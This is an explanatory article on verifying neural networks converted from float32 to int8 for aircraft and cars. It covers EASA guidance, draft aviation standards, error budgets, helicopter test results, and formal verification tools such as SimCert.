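The most direct evidence comes from repeating the tests with the converted network on the chip that will run it. Tests of the original network count as evidence for the converted one only if engineers can also show that the two give nearly the same results. A mathematical proof would cover untested inputs, but current proof methods work only on networks much smaller than an object detector.

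### Why the old evidence does not carry over

A company might spend a year testing a float32 pedestrian detector on recorded drives in rain, fog and darkness, and then convert it to int8 for the car. The int8 version will probably behave much like the original, but the float32 results cannot rule out a failure, because the car will run a different network from the one tested. Frank and Ardis deliberately trained a classifier that looked normal at full precision and lost 24 points of accuracy after conversion.

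Conversion can change a network even without any rounding. Gauffriau and colleagues give the example of max pooling, an operation that keeps only the largest number in each small window of an array. Some programs first add padding at the edges. Keras, a common training program, adds it only on the right and at the bottom, while PyTorch adds the same amount on opposite sides. Take the row 1, 9, 2, 8, 3, with windows two numbers wide and one position of padding:

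- Keras forms the windows (1, 9), (2, 8) and (3, padding), which give 9, 8, 3.
- PyTorch forms the windows (padding, 1), (9, 2) and (8, 3), which give 1, 9, 8.

Neither result contains a rounding error, but every later layer receives different numbers. According to Gauffriau and colleagues, the only valid way to convert this operation is to add the padding as a separate layer first.

In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer use the term "deployment divergence" for differences between the computer used for training and the one in the aircraft. They warn that these differences can be subtle unless engineers control them rigorously.

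### What EASA expects from aircraft makers

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, or EASA, addressed this problem in Issue 2 of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024. The concept paper is not a binding rule. It tells companies what evidence EASA is likely to expect when they apply for approval. In the terms used here, its main objectives for implementation are:

| Objective | What the company should do |
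|---|---|
| IMP-01 | Write down the requirements for the target model, including latency, memory and how far its outputs may differ from those of the trained model |
| IMP-02 | Validate these requirements and the description of the trained model |
| IMP-03 | Pass any new requirements on to the engineers responsible for the whole system and its safety |
| IMP-04 | Identify every change made to the model after training and validate its effect on behaviour and performance |
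| IMP-05 | Develop the target model under suitable standards for aviation software and hardware |
| IMP-06 | Verify that no change has harmed the properties the model is supposed to have |
| IMP-07 | Assess the differences between the training platform and the one used to verify the target model |
| IMP-08 | Measure the target model's performance on the test data |
| IMP-09 | Verify that it remains stable when inputs vary, for example because of sensor noise |
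| IMP-10 | Verify that it copes with adverse conditions, such as snow or fog, and with unfamiliar inputs |
| IMP-11 | Test it against its requirements on the target platform and together with the rest of the system |

EASA distinguishes between conversion, which changes the file format and removes parts of the network used only in training, and optimization, which adapts the network to the chip. EASA gives the choice of arithmetic as one example of optimization, so changing from float32 to int8 counts as optimization.

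An optimization is acceptable at this stage only if it leaves the model's behaviour and performance unchanged, within the tolerances set under IMP-01. EASA lets the company decide how large these tolerances are. If the optimized model falls outside them, the company has to take it back to the learning process and verify it there. A float16 detector will often stay within a small tolerance, but an int8 detector that loses three points of mAP probably will not.

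A company can skip IMP-07, the analysis of differences between platforms, if it verifies all the model's properties on the target platform. But this analysis does not replace IMP-08 to IMP-10, which require tests of the target model itself.

For IMP-06, EASA expects companies to need special techniques such as formal methods, which use mathematical proof instead of tests. EASA acknowledges elsewhere in the concept paper that these methods seem to work only for small regions of possible inputs. It also points out that existing hardware guidance does not cover the special features of GPUs and AI accelerators, such as interference between tasks. A company that wants to run an int8 detector on a GPU in an aircraft would therefore face open questions about both the network and the chip.

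### The unfinished aviation standard and the rules for cars

SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard for machine learning in aviation, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. Their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication, after reviewers sent in about 1,800 comments in a first ballot. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's web page, still lists the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026.

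The first issue will cover only networks that stop learning before they enter service, and only functions up to assurance level C. Aviation uses levels A to E, with A for functions whose failure could be catastrophic. The draft describes two stages. Engineers first design, train and verify the model. They then build the version for the aircraft from a precise description of the trained model and check that it behaves in the same way as the trained model.

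Interpretations differ on how closely the converted network must match the trained model. Gauffriau and colleagues understood the draft to require the aircraft's computer to reproduce the trained model's results exactly, which no int8 version of a float32 network could do. In later work, described below, some of the same organizations accept small differences as long as the model still meets its requirements.

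According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) thinks the draft focuses too much on the development process and too little on testing the finished product. The FAA expects each company to present evidence about the deployed system, such as its expected error and how much small changes in the input affect its output. It has already agreed on a method for approving one small network, which suggests cruising altitudes to pilots.

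EASA has continued without the standard. In November 2025, it formally proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act (EASA, 2026). AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026. In June 2026, EASA released a draft of Issue 3 of the concept paper, which extends the guidance to other AI techniques and to systems that work without a person present (EASA, 2026). Comments were due by 12 August.

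ISO 26262 is the main standard for the safety of vehicle electronics. It allows engineers to test a software unit away from the target computer, but they then have to analyse how the two environments differ and use this analysis to specify further tests on the target. For software developed from a model, the standard also lists back-to-back testing, in which engineers give the model and the finished code the same inputs and compare the outputs. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, supplements ISO 26262 with guidance on AI in road vehicles.

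Back-to-back testing suits a converted network well, but engineers need to decide in advance which differences are acceptable. With ordinary control software, they can usually expect the outputs to agree to several digits, but an int8 detector's outputs will differ from the float32 outputs on almost every image.

### An error budget for conversion

In *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025), Valot, Fabre and colleagues at Airbus Helicopters and the laboratory ONERA propose a way to set this tolerance. They use "semantics preservation" to mean that the target model still meets every requirement that the trained model met.

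The simplest case is a limit on the largest error. Let *y* be the true value for some input, *a* the trained model's output and *b* the target model's output. The target model's error is

*y* − *b* = (*y* − *a*) + (*a* − *b*)

The size of a sum is never greater than the sizes of its parts added together, so

|*y* − *b*| ≤ |*y* − *a*| + |*a* − *b*|

If the requirement allows an error of 10 units and the trained model is never wrong by more than 8, conversion may change the output by up to 2 units, which is the error budget. If the trained model is wrong by 10 on some input, the budget is zero and the target model has to reproduce the trained model's output exactly.

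The budget is cautious because it is calculated as if the conversion error always adds to the original error. Suppose the true value is 100, the trained model outputs 108 and the target model outputs 105. Conversion changed the output by 3, which is over budget, but it reduced the error from 8 to 5. A target model that exceeds the budget may therefore still meet the requirement, and engineers have to test it directly to find out.

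For a classifier, the budget depends on how far the correct category's score exceeds the next highest score. If no score changes by more than 0.2, this lead shrinks by at most 0.4. Suppose the trained model classifies 930 of 1,000 images correctly, with a lead of more than 0.4 on 912 of them. The target model then also classifies those 912 correctly, so its accuracy on the 1,000 images is at least 91.2%.

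For a detector, Valot and colleagues move the edges of each box in the directions that most reduce its overlap (IoU) with the correct box. Suppose a pedestrian fills a box 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and the detector's box is 36 by 96 with the same centre, giving an IoU of 0.86. If conversion can move each edge by 2 pixels, the detector's box could shrink to 32 by 92, which lowers the IoU to 0.74. Engineers repeat this for all boxes, calculate the average precision for several tolerances and choose the largest tolerance that still meets the requirement.

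This covers the coordinates but not the confidences, so an accurate box can still disappear if its confidence falls below the threshold. A usable budget for a detector would also need a tolerance for confidences. Valot and colleagues did not test their method on a detector.

### From pure mathematics to identical bits

The tolerance also determines how precisely engineers have to specify the calculation. Valot and colleagues define four levels, each of which adds detail to the one before:

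| Level | What engineers specify |
|---|---|
| SL0 | The mathematical functions, in exact real numbers |
| SL1 | The number formats, and what happens when a result is out of range |
| SL2 | The order of all additions and multiplications, and the approximations used for functions such as exponentials |
| SL3 | How the chip carries out each step, including how it rounds and where it stores intermediate results |

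The order of operations matters because floating-point arithmetic rounds after every step. In float32, adding 100,000,000 to −100,000,000 and then adding 1 gives 1. But if the chip first adds −100,000,000 and 1, the result rounds back to −100,000,000, because neighbouring float32 numbers of that size are 8 apart. Adding 100,000,000 then gives 0.

At SL3, even the compiler, which turns source code into machine instructions, can change the result. Some chips can multiply and add in a single instruction that rounds once, instead of two instructions that each round, and the compiler determines which is used. It may also move an intermediate result from a high-precision register into ordinary memory, which rounds it again.

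If the trained and target models match at SL3, their outputs are identical bit for bit and conversion uses none of the error budget. This takes a lot of work, because the engineers would have to reconstruct every detail of the training software, which changes with each new version. A match at a lower level takes less work but leaves larger differences between the outputs, so the trained model has to perform better than required to compensate.

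Int8 networks offer another way to get identical outputs, because adding integers gives the same result in any order as long as the total does not overflow. Engineers can therefore simulate the int8 network on a desktop computer, treat this simulation as the model to be verified and require the chip to match it exactly. This fits EASA's rule that a change affecting the model's behaviour goes back to the learning process. The method works only if the simulation copies the chip's rounding rules and overflow handling, and if no layer remains in floating point. Some manufacturers do not publish enough detail to build such a simulation.

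### Two helicopter networks at lower precision

Valot and colleagues tested their method on two networks for helicopters. One estimates the aircraft's weight from 20 measurements at each of 16 points in time. The other estimates the loads on the aircraft and has only three layers. Both were in float32 after training.

The engineers first calculated a tolerance for each requirement, such as the largest error, the average error and *R*² (the share of the variation in the true values that the model explains). They kept the strictest tolerance, 0.008 for the weight estimator and 0.015 for the load estimator. Then they ran the converted networks on 4,288 and 2,000 test samples and recorded the largest difference from the trained model.

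| Format | Weight estimator, largest difference | Accepted? | Load estimator, largest difference | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| float32 on an embedded processor | 0.0000007 | yes | 0.0000007 | yes |
| float16 | 0.003 | yes | 0.002 | yes |
| bfloat16 | 0.02 | no | 0.01 | no |
| 16-bit integers | 0.0004 | yes | 0.002 | yes |
| 14-bit integers | 0.002 | yes | 0.01 | no |
| 12-bit integers | 0.02 | no | 0.03 | no |
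| 10-bit integers | 0.03 | no | 0.1 | no |

The outcome depends on the number format as well as the number of bits. For the weight estimator, float16 passed but bfloat16, which has a shorter fraction, failed. Valot and colleagues did not test int8, but it would probably have failed, because even 10-bit integers exceeded both tolerances. They ran the lower-precision versions only on an Intel server, so the results for the embedded processor cover only float32.

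Two entries in the table look wrong. For the load estimator, bfloat16 and 14-bit integers differ from the trained model by 0.01, within the tolerance of 0.015, yet the paper marks both as failures. Rounding in the published figures might explain this.

There is a more serious problem with the tolerances themselves. For the mean squared error, Valot and colleagues calculate the largest possible increase as

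*ε*² + 2*ε* × |bias|

where *ε* is the tolerance and the bias is the trained model's average error, in which positive and negative errors cancel out. This formula is too optimistic. Suppose the trained model is wrong by +1 on one sample and by −1 on another. Its bias is zero and its mean squared error is 1. If conversion pushes each output another 0.1 in the wrong direction, the errors become +1.1 and −1.1, and the mean squared error rises to 1.21. The formula allows a rise to only 1.01.

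The correct limit uses the average size of the errors instead of the bias, which gives 1 + 0.01 + 0.2 = 1.21 in this example. The same mistake affects *R*², which set the strictest tolerance for both networks. Recalculating from the published figures gives a tolerance of about 0.003 for each. Float16 would then be borderline for the weight estimator. For the load estimator, float16 would still pass, but bfloat16 and 14-bit integers would clearly fail. The method is still sound, and measuring *R*² directly on the converted networks would show which of them meet the requirement.

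### Comparing outputs or repeating the tests

Repeating every test on the target avoids such calculations. With recorded images this is often quick, which leaves little reason to rely on an error budget. SMIRK's final test set has 202,712 images of pedestrians, which would take about 75 minutes at 22 milliseconds each, or a little more than three days on a board that needs 1.4 seconds per image.

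Road and flight tests are harder to repeat. A company may have tested the float32 detector over thousands of kilometres of driving or in an aircraft, and new tests would never meet exactly the same situations. But it can save the camera images from the original tests and run the target model on them. This shows what the target model would have detected, but not how the vehicle would have moved if those detections had changed its braking.

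Engineers can compare the outputs of the two models without labeling any images. They can run both models on eight hours of video, which contains 864,000 images at 30 images per second, and look only at the images where one model finds a pedestrian and the other does not. This lets them check far more images for conversion errors than they could label by hand. But the comparison does not reveal pedestrians that both models miss.

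A strict limit on the largest difference is less suitable for an int8 detector, because a single image in 864,000 can exceed it. Valot and colleagues suggest limiting how often the difference may exceed the tolerance instead. The statistical methods for counting new misses apply here too. Valot and colleagues also doubt that the ordinary test set is the best choice for this comparison, because its designers chose the images to test the trained model, not to reveal rounding errors. Engineers could, for example, add inputs that produce unusually large activations.

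The evidence applies only to the combination of network, software and chip that the engineers tested. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that, under EASA's approach, engineers must analyse which evidence is still valid after any change to the platform. Even the same int8 file can give different results on another CPU or with a new version of the software. An easy way to find such differences is to run the network on a fixed set of images after each update and compare the outputs with stored results. The timing evidence must also be reviewed after such changes, since IMP-01 also covers worst-case execution time.

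### Proving a limit on the difference

A proof can cover every input in a region, such as all images that differ from a given photograph by at most two brightness levels per pixel, while tests cover only the inputs that someone has tried. The error budget can therefore use proofs in place of measurements. If one proof shows that a float32 network's score for "pedestrian" is at least 0.5 above the threshold throughout this region, and another shows that conversion never changes the score by more than 0.3, then the int8 score is at least 0.2 above the threshold throughout the region.

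Comparing the two networks' output ranges is an obvious but poor way to bound the difference between their outputs. Suppose a network has a single weight of 0.53, which conversion rounds to 0.50, and an input between 0 and 10. The original output lies between 0 and 5.3, and the converted output lies between 0 and 5. From these ranges alone, the difference could be anything from −5 to 5.3.

But both networks always receive the same input *x*, so the difference is 0.53*x* − 0.50*x* = 0.03*x*, which is at most 0.3. Verification software therefore follows the difference directly from layer to layer. If *w* and *w′* are the original and rounded weights, and *x* is the original activation, then

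new difference = (*w* − *w′*) × *x* + *w′* × old difference

If the next weight is 2.00 and rounds to 1.98, the difference grows to at most 0.02 × 5.3 + 1.98 × 0.3 = 0.70. The first term is the error that this layer adds, and the second is the earlier error passing through it.

ReLU complicates the calculation because it treats positive and negative numbers differently. If the software cannot determine whether a ReLU's input is positive, it has to allow for both cases, usually by replacing the ReLU's bent line with two straight lines that enclose it. This makes the calculation manageable but widens the limits a little each time. After many layers, the proven limit may be much larger than any difference that can occur.

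Zhang, Song and Sun (2023) developed QEBVerif, which follows the difference in this way and also accounts for the rounding of activations. If the resulting limit is too loose to give an answer, QEBVerif turns the question into an optimization problem that a solver can answer exactly, but this takes much longer.

### Why integer networks are hard to verify

Engineers could also skip the comparison and prove the required property directly for the int8 network, but this is difficult. A ReLU in real numbers has two linear pieces, while an int8 activation is a step function with up to 256 steps. The verification software has to account for these steps, and their number multiplies from layer to layer.

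Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2021) proved that verifying quantized networks exactly is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem solvable with memory that grows polynomially with the problem's size, however long it takes. The same problem for ReLU networks that use real numbers is in NP, a class most computer scientists believe is easier. These results describe the worst case, so software can still verify particular quantized networks.

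Engineers also cannot assume that a proof for a network at one precision holds at a higher one. Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2020) found that adding bits can make a network lose a property it had with fewer. For example, suppose a number has to stay below 0.5 and its exact value is 0.49. With a step of 0.2, it rounds to 0.4 and meets the requirement, but with a finer step of 0.1, it rounds to 0.5 and fails.

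Many programs that verify floating-point networks treat the network's numbers as real numbers, but the network that runs in the car rounds after every operation. Jia and Rinard (2020) used this difference to find images that a verified network misclassified, although the proof appeared to rule such errors out. If a proof shows only that the correct category's score is always higher by at least 0.0000001, a rounding error of 0.000001 can reverse the order.

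A proof can account for rounding either by establishing a margin larger than the greatest possible rounding error or by including the rounding itself. For an int8 network, the proof can follow exactly the same integer calculations as the chip. Such a proof is harder to find, but it leaves no rounding difference between the network that was verified and the one that runs.

### SimCert: a guarantee for most inputs

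*SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) tries to prove that the difference between the original and converted networks stays within a tolerance *ε* for at least a share *γ* of the inputs in a region, such as 99%. A traditional proof fails if the difference is too large for even one input, so it cannot distinguish a converted network that deviates too far for 0.5% of inputs from one that does so for 10%. For a given image, SimCert gives a certified radius, which is how far each input value may change before the guarantee no longer holds.

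The software first calculates a lower and an upper limit for the difference, each of which depends on the input in a simple linear way. Then it has to work out how often these limits stay within the tolerance. Earlier software used Hoeffding's inequality, which needs only the range of a random quantity. If the quantity has a range of width *K*, the probability that it exceeds its average by *t* or more is at most

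exp(−2*t*² / *K*²)

SimCert uses Bernstein's inequality, which also takes the variance *σ*² into account:

exp(−*t*² / (2*σ*² + 2*Mt*/3))

where *M* is the largest possible distance from the average. This gives a better result when the quantity usually stays close to its average, as Li and colleagues expect for the small differences between a network and its compressed version.

In an example with a single input *x* between −1 and 1, the difference has a lower limit of 0.09*x* − 0.45 and an upper limit of 0.03*x* + 0.40, and the tolerance is 0.5. Hoeffding's inequality proves that the difference is within the tolerance for at least 13.9% of inputs, and Bernstein's raises this minimum to 23.6%.

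Both figures are far below what the limits imply. The upper limit never exceeds 0.43, and the lower one falls below −0.5 only when *x* is below about −0.56. The difference is therefore within the tolerance for at least 78% of input values. This direct calculation is easy for a network with one input but difficult for one with thousands, so SimCert needs an inequality. The example shows how much such a method can underestimate a network.

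The published formulas have two gaps that matter for int8. They contain no term for rounding the activations, so they describe a network in which only the weights have changed. They also carry limits through a layer correctly only when the weights are positive. If an activation lies between 1 and 3, multiplying it by −2 gives a number between −6 and −2, so the activation's upper limit gives the product's lower limit. The formulas omit this swap, so a certificate is valid only if the software performs it.

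The 99% in the certificate refers to random changes to the input, in which each pixel varies independently of the others. Rain, headlights or a pedestrian taking a step change many pixels together, and the remaining 1% could include the images that matter for braking. Even a correct certificate therefore would not mean that a braking system works 99% of the time.

### The distance to an object detector

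Li and colleagues tested SimCert on ACAS Xu, MNIST and CIFAR-10, and report larger certified radii than existing methods give. ACAS Xu is a set of small networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft. Each has five inputs, six hidden layers of 50 units and about 13,000 weights. MNIST and CIFAR-10 are datasets of small images, with 784 and 3,072 input values per image.

YOLO26s has 9.5 million weights, about 730 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. A 640 × 640 pixel colour image has about 1.2 million input values, 400 times as many as a CIFAR-10 picture. Because the proven limits tend to widen with every layer, a faster computer alone would not be enough to verify a network this large.

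Detectors also contain operations that these methods do not cover. SimCert's formulas assume ReLUs, but many YOLO detectors use SiLU. If a detector uses non-maximum suppression, a small difference in the network's output does not guarantee a small difference in the final detections.

There is also no mathematical definition of which images contain a pedestrian, so no proof can show that the int8 detector finds every pedestrian on the road. A proof can show that two networks agree on all images close to a given photograph, but engineers still have to rely on tests of the target model. Proofs are more realistic for small networks with a few measured inputs, such as the helicopter load estimator or the network that suggests cruising altitudes.
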